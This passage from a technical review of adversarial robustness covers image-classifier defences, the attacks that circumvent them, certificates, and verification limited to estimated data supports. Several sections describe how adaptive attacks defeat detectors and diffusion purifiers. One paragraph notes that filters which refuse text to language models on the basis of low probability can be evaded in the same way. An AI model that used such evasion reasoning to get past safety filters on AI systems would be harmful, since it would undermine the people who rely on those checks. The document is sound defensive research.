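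Pal and colleagues give an example on the unit sphere. Points in class 1 lie at a distance from a point P that is uniform between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful limit. Pal and colleagues place the decision boundary where the classes meet, at a distance of 0.1 from P. A perturbation of size ε = 0.01 can then move about 10% of class 1 across the boundary.

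In many dimensions, it is much better to put the boundary farther from P. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from P. If we move the boundary to a distance of 0.5, all of class 1 is still classified correctly after changes of up to 0.4, and so is all of class 2 except a fraction smaller than 10<sup>−50</sup>. The separation between the two supports is zero, so no classifier can be correct throughout the tube for any positive ε. Yet robust accuracy is almost exactly 100%, because the part of class 2 near P has almost no probability.

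In a second example, the classes lie on two thin, flat slabs that cross each other. Their supports overlap, but in any number of dimensions the theorem still gives a classifier with a robust error of little more than 2ε, or about 2% for ε = 0.01.

### Existence, learning and training

A robust classifier exists for the concentric spheres, namely the rule that switches at radius 1.15. It also matters whether a learner can find one with feasible data and computation, and whether ordinary training does find one. The quadratic network reached a perfect solution with enough samples but not with one million, and the network with two hidden layers did not reach one even after 50 million samples.

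The theorems of Shafahi, Fawzi and Pal concern whether a robust classifier can exist. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) derives a limit on robust accuracy for two known class distributions from how similar an attacker can make them. For example, each of the 1,000 fragile coordinates in the previous section equals 0.1 times the label plus Gaussian noise. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.1 against the label gives both classes the same distribution, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%, although an ordinary accuracy of 99.9% is possible.

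*Concave Certificates* (2026) makes the volume condition of Pal and colleagues exact for a finite data set. Under the new condition, a classifier is robust on the data if and only if the data is "exactly concentrated" with respect to that classifier. Because the condition refers to the classifier, we cannot use it to determine in advance whether a data set allows a robust classifier.

Estimating the best possible robustness from samples can also be unstable. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) shows that a slight change in the distribution can make the lowest achievable robust error jump, and that the best classifiers for a sequence of distributions need not approach the best classifier for their limit. For example, suppose each class is a single point and the attacker can move each input by up to 1. If the points are 2.001 apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists.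 If they are exactly 2 apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, and the lowest achievable robust error for equally common classes is 50%. We could not distinguish these cases using measurements with an error of 0.001.

Learning a robust classifier can be hard even when one exists. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning sometimes needs more data than ordinary learning. They also cite a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that few examples are enough if a robust classifier exists and computing time is unlimited. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), in some problems ordinary learning is efficient and the data is sufficient to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Statistical-query algorithms use the data only through estimated averages. The problems in that paper are specially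 constructed, so they do not show that the same difficulty arises with photographs.

Training can also move away from a robust solution. Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with all its coefficients correct and then trained it. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. Higher confidence on typical points lowers the loss, but it also creates errors that almost no random sample hits. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses concentration on the group of rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. This result applies to one kind of network, so it leaves open whether a more robust classifier exists for the same data.

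The resolution experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also point to training. They trained networks on the same images at several resolutions and measured the change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For one adversarially trained network on the seed images, the mean squared change fell from 0.00067 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.000047 at 256 by 256. Both changes have a straight-line length of about 3.

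But a classifier could average each 4 by 4 block of a larger image and then apply the small-image network. Averaging shortens any perturbation by a factor of at least four, so an attacker would need a perturbation of length about 11. If the attack on the small images found nearly the smallest change that works, and averaging preserves the network's accuracy, this classifier would be much more robust than the one that training produced for the larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the vulnerability comes from the data's geometry and how much from the networks.

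## Can a defence reject off-support inputs or move them back?

If adversarial examples lie off the support, a defence could leave the classifier unchanged and either reject every off-support input or replace it with a nearby input on the support. Rejection would work if the defender knew the support and the classifier made no mistakes on it. Replacement would also require the classes to be far enough apart. In practice the support is unknown, so defences use a generative model in its place. Kindermans and Staats note that these defences have "a poor record of success".

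### Two algorithms

A detector refuses suspicious inputs:

1. Train a model on clean inputs and choose a score s(x) that measures how unlike them an input is. The score can be a low density, or the distance between x and the model's reconstruction of x.
2. Choose a threshold τ that nearly all clean inputs stay below.
3. Refuse x if s(x) > τ, and otherwise classify it.

A projection defence replaces the input:

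1. Train a generator G that turns latent numbers z into inputs like the data.
2. For each input x, search for the z that makes G(z) closest to x.
3. Classify G(z) instead of x.

In the example of the two circles with radii 1 and 1.3, suppose an attacker moves (1, 0) to (1.1, 0). A perfect detector rejects the new point, and a perfect projection returns it to (1, 0). If the attacker instead moves the point to (1.2, 0), the detector still rejects it, but the projection returns (1.3, 0), which is on the wrong circle.

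In practice, a perfect detector would reject every real input, because even slight sensor noise moves inputs off the circles. The threshold therefore has to allow some distance from the support, and attackers can stay within that distance too. On CIFAR-10, measurements by Shamir and colleagues imply that the average image is about 0.3 from an adversarial example. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4 brightness levels out of 255 typically moves an image just as far. A detector that uses distance alone therefore cannot reject such attacks without also rejecting slightly grainy photographs.

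### MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

MagNet (2017) does both with autoencoders. Its detector rejects inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, and its "reformer" passes the reconstruction of the remaining inputs to the classifier. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe it as one of the strongest defences against "oblivious" attackers, who prepare their adversarial examples on the undefended network and don't know a defence exists. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and “Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks” are Not Robust*, took the defence into account and defeated it with "only a slight increase in distortion". A companion study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), bypassed ten detectors.

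PixelDefend, a defence by Song and colleagues, replaces each value in an image in turn with the most probable value under a PixelCNN, within a fixed distance of the original. An adaptive attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

Defense-GAN (2018) is the projection algorithm with a GAN as the generator. It resisted attack better than PixelDefend. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* completely circumvented six defences but only partly circumvented Defense-GAN. The paper explains that such defences had looked strong because most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, and a defence with a search or a random step often has no useful gradient. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples exist.

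*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) later tested other generative models in the same role. The task was to decide whether the person in a photograph of a face was wearing eyeglasses, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255.

| Model that replaces the input | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.43% | 0.00% |
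| GAN, search for the closest image | 97.76% | 10.80% |
| GAN, search that starts from an encoder's guess | 99.37% | 26.37% |
| GAN, encoder's guess only | 93.95% | 75.00% |

The autoencoder probably failed because it reproduces its input accurately enough to preserve the perturbation. The encoder's estimate discards more of the perturbation, but also information that the classifier needs. The 75% is only an upper bound, because the attack used approximate gradients.

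### Which assumptions fail

| What goes wrong | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| The model accepts inputs unlike the data, or cannot produce some real inputs | The model has learned the support |
| The closest output belongs to another class | The separation between classes is more than twice the perturbation |
| The classifier mislabels the replacement | The classifier is correct on everything the model can produce |
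| One input fools both the detector and the classifier | The detector is itself robust |

Better generative models address only the failure to learn the support. This failure is fairly common. For example, a generative model can assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. Even a perfect projection leaves an adversarial example on the support unchanged, because the closest point on the support is the example itself. Stutz and colleagues found such examples on a manifold they knew exactly.

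An attacker who faces a detector must also keep the detector's score below its threshold. This is usually a weak restriction in thousands of dimensions. Suppose the classifier's output and the detector's score are both roughly linear near an image, and the angle between their gradients is θ. The shortest attack that leaves the score unchanged is then 1/sin θ times as long as the shortest attack without a detector. At 60°, it is 15% longer, and if the gradients are perpendicular, it is the same length. This is consistent with the slight increase in distortion that Carlini and Wagner needed. Filters that refuse text because a language model assigns it low probability are also detectors, and they rely on the same assumption.

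### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, the defence that Nie and colleagues proposed, avoids searching for the closest image. It has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input xₐ. The noisy image is √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · η, where η is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level t\* rises from 0 to 1.
2. Run a diffusion model backwards from t\* to 0. Each small step removes some noise by following the learned score and adds a little fresh noise.
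3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues used t\* = 0.1 for their main CIFAR-10 test. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90 and gives the noise a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels relative to the image. The attacker can change each value by at most 8 levels, so the noise is much larger than the perturbation. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image's content.

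Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise steadily reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between the distributions of clean and attacked images. But similar distributions don't guarantee correct labels. If an attacker swaps the points on the inner and outer circles, the distribution stays the same, so the divergence is zero even before noise is added, yet every label is wrong.

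Their other theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the perturbation plus terms that grow with t\*. This gives a reason to keep the noise low, but a bound larger than the perturbation can never show that purification brings an image closer to the original. For a CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1, one of these terms is about 27 at 95% confidence, while the perturbation's length is at most 3.5 on the same scale.

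DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.02% on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. On a random subset of 512 test images, its robust accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. DiffPure also did well against attacks that were not used in adversarial training. Against an attack that slightly warps the image, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on ordinary pixel attacks.

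When they replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They attributed the fall to the loss of randomness. That could mean that randomness protects images, or that it mainly makes the attack harder to compute.

### The re-evaluations

Attacking DiffPure requires gradients through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a great deal of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead approximated the defence with fewer denoising steps and differentiated through those directly. They got very different figures for the same defence:

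| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradients that treat the purifier as if it returned its input | 81.45% |
| PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, direct gradients | 63.60% |
| PGD, direct gradients | 46.84% |

Both PGD attacks averaged their gradients over many random runs of the defence. For GDMP, another diffusion defence, accuracy fell from 75.59% under the weakest kind of attack in the table to 24.06% when the attack used direct gradients.

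That attack is so weak here because a diffusion model substantially changes even a clean image, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). Compression and blurring return almost the same image, so ignoring them when calculating the gradient does little harm. *ADBM* (2024) put DiffPure at 45.83% with its own attack and 51.13% with Lee and Kim's procedure.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* then tested how much of the remaining robustness was due to randomness by using the same random numbers for the attack and the test, so that the attacker faced a fixed function. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% with averaged gradients, and 23.7% with the same random numbers. The purified image depends far more on the random numbers than on the perturbation. Attacks prepared for different sets of random numbers had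 a mean correlation of just 0.08, and averaging over many sets raised this only to 0.17.

The 23.7% is not the defence's accuracy in use, because a real attacker doesn't know the random numbers in advance. But an attacker may be able to try more than once, and *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing each attacked image once understates this risk. If an image succeeds against 30% of random purifications, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 97% of the time. In a limited test on 64 correctly classified images, *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, or nine images.

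Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, dispute that purification projects adversarial examples onto the data manifold. They argue that a gradient-based attack effectively targets the diffusion model, so that the "purified" images themselves follow an adversarial distribution. They say the defence "collapses" once an evaluation allows for randomness and repeated submission. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure under their low-frequency attack. This result isn't directly comparable with the 46.84% because the attack is guided by how similar images look, not by a limit on each colour value.

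### What purification does to a perturbation

The re-evaluations are consistent with diffusion models giving some protection. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found that purification with fixed random numbers shrank the region around an image to about a quarter of its radius. The purified region was centred on a different image, but it was small enough that the classifier often gave all of it one label. As the noise increased from 10 steps to 150, the length of random perturbations after purification fell from 55% to 20% of the original, and robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

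If the data is Gaussian, a denoising step of size h along the score multiplies a perturbation in a direction of variance σ² by 1 − h/σ². Suppose the variance is 1 along the manifold and 0.01 across it, and h is 0.005. After five steps, a perturbation across the manifold has 3% of its original length, while one along the manifold still has 98%. In this model, purification does roughly what a projection defence should, removing most of an off-manifold perturbation, but it gives no protection against errors on the manifold.

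Researchers continue to propose new purifiers. *TARO* reports much greater robustness than DiffPure to the low-frequency attack, based on three trials of 64 images each. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) states that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with averaged gradients is more effective, but it uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training. Because DiffPure's figures fell under stronger attacks, these results need independent tests with such attacks too.

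*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that process images of web-shop pages. It finds that robustness comes from the overall noise level, and that estimating from each input where to add noise, or how much, brings no further benefit. With JPEG compression, a defence that takes much less computation, an adaptive attack reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% on 60 pages.

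### A certificate that does not need the support

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses nearly the same components as DiffPure but comes with a proof. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input, denoises the result and classifies it. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Its certificate comes from earlier work on randomized smoothing by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. If the true probability of the winning label is p > 1/2, no perturbation with a length below

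σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

can change that label. As before, Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

To see why, let A be the set of all noisy images that the denoiser and classifier together label "frog". The noisy copies of x land in A with probability p. If an attacker moves x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ but keeps its shape. Of all sets with probability p, the one that loses the most probability is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and which lies on the side the cloud moves away from. The probability of "frog" is therefore still at least

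Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half if ‖δ‖ is below the certified length.

The proof uses the shape of the noise, which the defender chooses, and assumes nothing about A. The certificate is therefore valid however well the denoiser works, and whether x is a photograph or television static. A denoiser that has not learned the support makes the labels of the noisy copies disagree more often, which lowers p and shortens the certified length.

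For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an input "frog". With 99.9% confidence, p is above 0.993, and the certified length is about 0.62. If a poor denoiser lowers p to 0.6, the certified length is only 0.06. A good model of the data therefore helps, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* notes that diffusion models have produced non-trivial certificates as denoisers.

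The certificate guarantees only that the majority vote's label stays the same. A single random run may give a different label, and the majority label may be wrong. The certificate also covers much smaller changes than the DiffPure tests allow. For a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.62 covers every change of up to 2.8 brightness levels per colour value, whereas changes of up to 8 levels can have a length of 1.74.

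DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, so a majority vote over many DiffPure runs would have a certificate. At the noise level used for CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 99% of runs agreed, the certified length would be about 0.4, or 1.8 brightness levels per colour value. To certify changes of up to 8 levels per colour value, the probability p that a run agrees with the majority would have to be within 10<sup>−24</sup> of 1, which no feasible number of runs could establish. Any robustness at 8 levels therefore depends on how this denoiser and classifier behave.

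### Training with an estimated manifold

A model of the manifold can also be used only during training, as in the on-manifold adversarial training of Stutz and colleagues. The result is an ordinary classifier, with no detector or purifier that could hide its gradients. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, use this approach for data sets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. They argue that ordinary adversarial training on rare classes wastes effort on perturbed images that no longer resemble the class.

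Their method works with the network's features, the 512 numbers that its last layer turns into a label. For each class y, a small generator G<sub>y</sub> produces feature vectors like those of clean images. The distance of an image's features u from the class manifold is

d<sub>y</sub>(u) = min<sub>z</sub> ‖u − G<sub>y</sub>(z)‖².

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, while Xian and colleagues look for the one that maximises loss − λd<sub>y</sub>(u). A perturbation that leaves the manifold is therefore chosen only if the added loss outweighs the penalty. A separate term encourages equal angles between the weight vectors of different classes.

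They tested the method on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | All classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 25.9% | 12.1% |
| With the manifold penalty | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| With equal angles | 28.6% | 14.9% |
| With both | 34.6% | 20.0% |

The best competing method reached 31.5% on all classes and 16.1% on rare ones. The manifold penalty alone therefore has a modest effect, mostly on rare classes, and much of the improvement appears only when Xian and colleagues combine the two terms. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because in another comparison with the same imbalance they report 31.5% for the full method instead of 34.6%.

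It is unclear how well the generators represent a manifold. According to the published formula, training minimises the average squared distance between G<sub>y</sub>(z) and the features of a random image of the class, with z drawn independently of the image. The generator that minimises this distance returns the class average for every z, so its "manifold" would be a single point. But Xian and colleagues also report that searching longer for the best z improved robustness. A longer search could not help if every z gave the same output, so their code may differ from the formula.

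Their theorem bounds the robust risk, the average loss under the worst perturbation, above by the training objective plus a term that shrinks like 1/λ. It assumes that the loss is bounded, each class lies on a manifold in feature space, and regions far from the manifold have negligible probability. The proof relies on this last assumption to exclude adversarial examples far from the manifold. But robust risk covers every point an attacker can move an input to, however rarely clean inputs occur there.

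The proof also adds the penalty to the loss, but the training method subtracts it. Adding it makes the theorem trivial, because a nonnegative penalty can only raise the objective, and no manifold assumption is needed. The theorem can fail when the penalty is subtracted. Suppose a classifier has zero loss on the manifold, but an attacker can always reach a point with a loss of 5 and a squared distance of 0.5 from the manifold. With λ = 20, that point contributes 5 − 10 = −5, so the training attack stays on the manifold, where the contribution is 0. If there are no other errors, the objective is zero for this and every larger λ, while the robust risk remains 5. The experimental results do not depend on the theorem, because AutoAttack could leave the manifold.

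## What is a guarantee worth if it covers only valid inputs?

A guarantee about every possible input would not depend on the support, but for image classifiers such guarantees tend to be meaningless or false. "Every image gets the right label" is meaningless for television static, which has no right label. "The network never gives a confident label to an image that shows nothing" is meaningful but false for ordinary networks. Salvatore and colleagues produced images that still look like noise but that a standard network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat".

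Verifiers therefore restrict their proofs to a smaller set, usually the perturbation balls around a finite list of test images. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, objects that this shows robustness only near those images, and proposes checking it on the outputs of a generative model instead. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, add that small pixel noise does not cover changes that matter in use, such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway. Specifying the plausible inputs directly would require them to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway". A generator can take the place of that definition, because a few numbers describe each image it can produce.

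### Proofs over a generator's outputs

The basic step is to feed the generator's output into the network under test. The generator and the network then form one larger network with only a few inputs, which existing verification tools can handle.

Katz and colleagues did this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The controller receives a picture from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey values, and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Katz and colleagues trained a GAN on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator to produce the view from any given position and heading. The GAN also takes two latent numbers, which account for other variation, such as how much of the dashed centre line is visible. The proof has four steps:

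1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the controller could choose for any position, heading and latent numbers in the allowed range.
3. Use the equations of motion to list the cells that the aircraft could reach next. The list may include some that it cannot reach, but it never omits one that it can.
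4. Follow these lists from cell to cell. If no path from a starting cell leads off the runway, that cell is safe.

The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway wherever it starts across the runway's width, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

These guarantees hold for generated pictures. The generator has only four inputs, while the pictures have 128 dimensions, so practically no real picture exactly matches a generated one. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one. These distances are useful for comparing generators, but they don't extend the proof to pictures that are only close to a generated one. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated variation with pixel noise to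 future work. They also limited the two latent inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, because the generator often produced flawed pictures near the edges. This removed 36% of the latent space from the proof, although they report little effect on the distances.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes this approach as the state of the art and notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images a system might encounter.

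Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, prove properties of much larger networks, but only along a line. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two latent points. Decoding the points between them gives a head that gradually turns from one side to the other. They aim to prove that a second network, which detects 40 attributes such as "bald" or "young", gives the same answer for every image along the line.

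Ordinary verifiers fail here because they enclose the images in a convex set. Such a set also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, which shows two overlaid faces and is not an image the generator produces. Mirman and colleagues instead track the line itself. Each layer turns a straight segment into a chain of straight segments, with a new corner wherever a neuron switches on or off. When there are too many segments, the method replaces groups of short ones with boxes that contain them, which makes the result less precise but keeps the proof valid.

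One proof showed that the classifier's answers for 32 of the 40 attributes never changed as a head turned. Another showed that 30 answers stayed constant as a moustache was gradually added. The answer for "no beard" did change, and the proof showed that the original answer held on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line in latent space that adds the moustache. These bounds are tight, but a line has zero volume in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions, so the proof covers one transformation and not the whole support. If an answer does change, the generator may also be at fault.

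Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use a generator to replace the perturbation ball instead of the whole support. They collect pairs of images, such as a clear photograph and a foggy version of it, and train a generator g(z, x) that turns x into altered versions of itself. The learned perturbation set of x is

{g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

This set must contain a close approximation of each real altered image. For blur, weather and similar corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, the average approximation error was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value is off by about 18 levels out of 255, so the real corrupted images are near the set but not in it.

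Wong and Kolter chose ε so that the latent codes of 25%, 50% or 75% of the corrupted images fell within it. At the 50% setting, a network adversarially trained on the learned set had a robust accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 37.2% for one trained directly on the corrupted images. At the 75% setting, the figures were 55.6% and 17.8%. These figures were measured with attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. They also don't cover the corruptions whose codes lie beyond ε, which are half of them at the 50% setting and a quarter at the 75% setting.

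### Adding up the failure probability

To get from a proof about an estimated set A to a statement about real inputs, we also need to know how often real inputs fall outside A. For an input x drawn from the data distribution,

Pr[failure] ≤ Pr[x is outside A] + Pr[x is inside A and the network fails].

Suppose 2% of natural inputs fall outside A and a proof rules out every failure inside A. The failure probability is then at most 2%. If the network is right on 90% of the inputs outside A, it fails on only 0.2% of natural inputs, but the proof cannot show this.

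A figure of 2% is realistic for simple images. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trained variational autoencoders to separate valid from invalid images. Their validator wrongly rejected 0.3% of the MNIST test digits and 2.4% of the SVHN house numbers. It also accepted 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 photographs used as examples of invalid house numbers.

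We have to estimate the first term, the share of inputs that fall outside A, from fresh inputs. If 200 of 10,000 fall outside A, we can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below 2.3%. We need a way to check whether an input is in A, but we don't need labels. The training pictures that Katz and colleagues used for their distances are not fresh, because the generator was trained on them.

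If we have to sample anyway, we could instead test the network directly. A flawless test on 10,000 fresh labelled inputs gives the earlier bound of about 0.03%, which is much better than 2% and needs no proof or estimated set. The proof is more useful when the frequencies of inputs change. If the aircraft starts near the edge of the runway more often than before, the 0.03% bound no longer applies, but the proof still covers every picture in A, so we need to remeasure only the share outside A.

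The bound also gets weaker when a system makes many decisions in a row. If the aircraft's controller used one picture per second for 16 seconds, and each had a 2% chance of being outside A, the chance that at least one was outside could be as high as 32%. A single picture outside A might do no harm, but the proof assumes that all of them are covered.

### When an adversary chooses the input

The 2% is a probability under the data distribution, but an attacker doesn't draw inputs from that distribution. Inputs outside A are rare among natural images but make up nearly all of the input space, so an attacker can supply one every time. The first term then rises from 2% to 100%, and the bound is useless even though the proof inside A is still correct. If attackers supply only 1% of the inputs, the bound on the overall failure rate is 1% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 3%. But attackers also choose which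 failures to cause, so a low overall rate may not be reassuring.

A system could refuse every input outside A. The 2% would then be the share of natural inputs refused, and any input an attacker sent would be either refused or covered by the proof. This works only if the proof covers every input the system accepts. The runway generator's outputs are too thin a set for that, because any check loose enough to accept real pictures would also accept pictures the proof doesn't cover. Refusing an input can also be unsafe, since a moving aircraft must still be controlled.

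*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* avoids the mismatch by making refusal part of the network. For each class i, the method computes a number Kᵢ that limits how much the class's score yᵢ can change per unit of distance, anywhere in the input space. If class j has the highest score, the network compares yⱼ with

max<sub>i≠j</sub> [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε],

and abstains unless yⱼ is larger. For example, suppose ε is 0.14, both limits are 4, and the scores are 5 for "frog" and 2 for "airplane". The threshold is 2 + 8 × 0.14 = 3.12, so the network answers "frog". If the score for "airplane" were 4.5, the threshold would be 5.62 and the network would abstain.

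Whenever the network gives a label, no change to the input smaller than ε can alter the underlying classifier's prediction. As with denoised smoothing, this guarantee holds whether or not the input is in the support, but it doesn't ensure that the label is correct, so the network will label static a frog if its score for "frog" is high enough.

In practice, the network abstains on many ordinary photographs, although ideally it would abstain only off the data manifold. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 36/255 in ℓ2 distance, it was correct on 77.0% of test images before certification, and both correct and certified on 58.4%. It abstained on the other 18.6% of test images even though its underlying answer was right. This ε is small, equivalent to changing every colour value by about two thirds of a brightness level.

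### Do automatic validators agree with people?

Software testers face a similar problem when they generate test images. Many tools start from a real image and alter it until the classifier makes a mistake. These tools often try to increase neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. Dola and colleagues ran three such tools on eight classifiers for MNIST and SVHN. According to their validator, an average of 42% of the generated tests were invalid, and one tool produced only invalid tests.

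Invalid tests can make a test set look more thorough. In one network with 52 neurons, the valid tests activated 36, and adding the invalid ones raised this to 42. Dola and colleagues therefore changed one of the tools to also search for images to which the validator assigned high probability. The changed tool produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. But they used the same validator to guide the search and to decide which tests were valid, and no people checked the results.

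Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people whether generated images were valid. An image counted as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. In the study, 220 people assessed images from five generators, and only images on which both assessors agreed were used. Riccio and Tonella compared these judgments with the results of two validators based on variational autoencoders, the one by Dola and colleagues and SelfOracle. The table shows how often each validator agreed with people.

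| Images | Validator by Dola and colleagues | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67% | 83% |
| SVHN | 70% | 76% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% |

Validators and people agreed on 78% of images overall. The ImageNet figure of 87% is less impressive than it looks, because both validators accepted every generated ImageNet image. It is therefore just the average share of those images that people also considered valid.

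On MNIST, the validators were mostly too strict. The generator DeepXplore often brightens the black background, a change that people ignore but that was absent from the autoencoders' training data. Dola's validator agreed with people on only 11% of DeepXplore's images. It rejected 65 that people could read and accepted all 18 that people rejected. So some of the 42% of tests that Dola and colleagues counted as invalid were probably readable digits.

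A valid image can still be a bad test if its label has changed. The generators' tests label every altered "5" as a 5, so any other answer counts as a mistake. On SVHN, people judged that only 38% of the valid images had kept their original label. For Sinvad, a generator that alters latent numbers, the share was 9%, although people considered 90% of its SVHN images valid. Most of the "mistakes" it found there were therefore measured against the wrong label. A proof that a classifier's label stays constant over a generator's outputs would have the same problem, since the correct label may change. The evidence is limited to a few hundred images per digit data set and 80 for ImageNet, with each set made from a single class ("5" or "pizza").

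Later work still relies on generative models. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes methods that concentrate both testing and verification on regions a generative model identifies as meaningful. It concludes that distribution-aware testing finds more meaningful faults but cannot give a deterministic guarantee of safety. Newer tools by Dola and colleagues, listed in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), measure coverage through combinations of features and deliberately generate rare inputs. Rare inputs are a sensible target, but a generative model has the least training data for them.

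### Which failures count?

Dola and colleagues argue that invalid tests create work with little benefit, because developers have to examine each failure and may stop using a tool that mostly reports failures on unreadable images. Riccio and Tonella argue more narrowly that pixel perturbations rarely occur in use unless a camera malfunctions, so tools that produce them are more relevant to security testing than to testing whether a system does its ordinary job.

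The opposing view is that attackers have no reason to stay within the support. Wong and Kolter list demonstrated attacks, including patterned glasses that fool face recognition, graffiti on traffic signs, objects shaped to avoid detection by laser sensors, and barely noticeable films on camera lenses. A training set may contain nothing like these, and many are not small changes in pixel values. A guarantee that excluded such inputs as "off the support" would leave out the attacks a defender most needs to consider.

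Part of the disagreement comes from using "valid" to mean either that an input is in the support or that it has a correct label. A stop sign with graffiti may be outside the support, but it still has a correct label, so misreading it is a failure. Static has no correct label for a traffic-sign classifier, and labeling it as a sign does no harm if the camera never produces static. But a face-recognition lock should reject meaningless inputs. If it opens for a picture of static, it has a security flaw, because someone can use that picture to get in.

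A guarantee limited to an estimated support is most useful where nobody is trying to cause a failure and the source of inputs is stable, as with a runway camera, a factory inspection system or a medical scanner. The main task in these settings is to keep measuring how many inputs fall outside the estimated support. Spam filters, malware detectors and face-recognition locks need guarantees that cover every input an attacker could use to achieve their aim. A spammer can rewrite a message completely as long as it still sells the product.

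Road vehicles fall between these cases. Most of what their cameras record is natural, but a passer-by can put a sticker on a sign without being able to control every pixel of the image. Learned perturbation sets suit this situation if the training pairs include the kinds of changes people can make to real signs. Huang's theory likewise specifies the data manifold separately from the changes an attacker can make, so an assumption about one does not determine the other.

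## Does a support separate valid from invalid inputs for language models?

A standard language model gives every finite text nonzero probability, so its own support cannot separate valid from invalid inputs. The distribution of text that people write might have a smaller support, but nobody knows exactly which texts it contains. Filters that approximate this support reject some ordinary requests and accept harmful ones.

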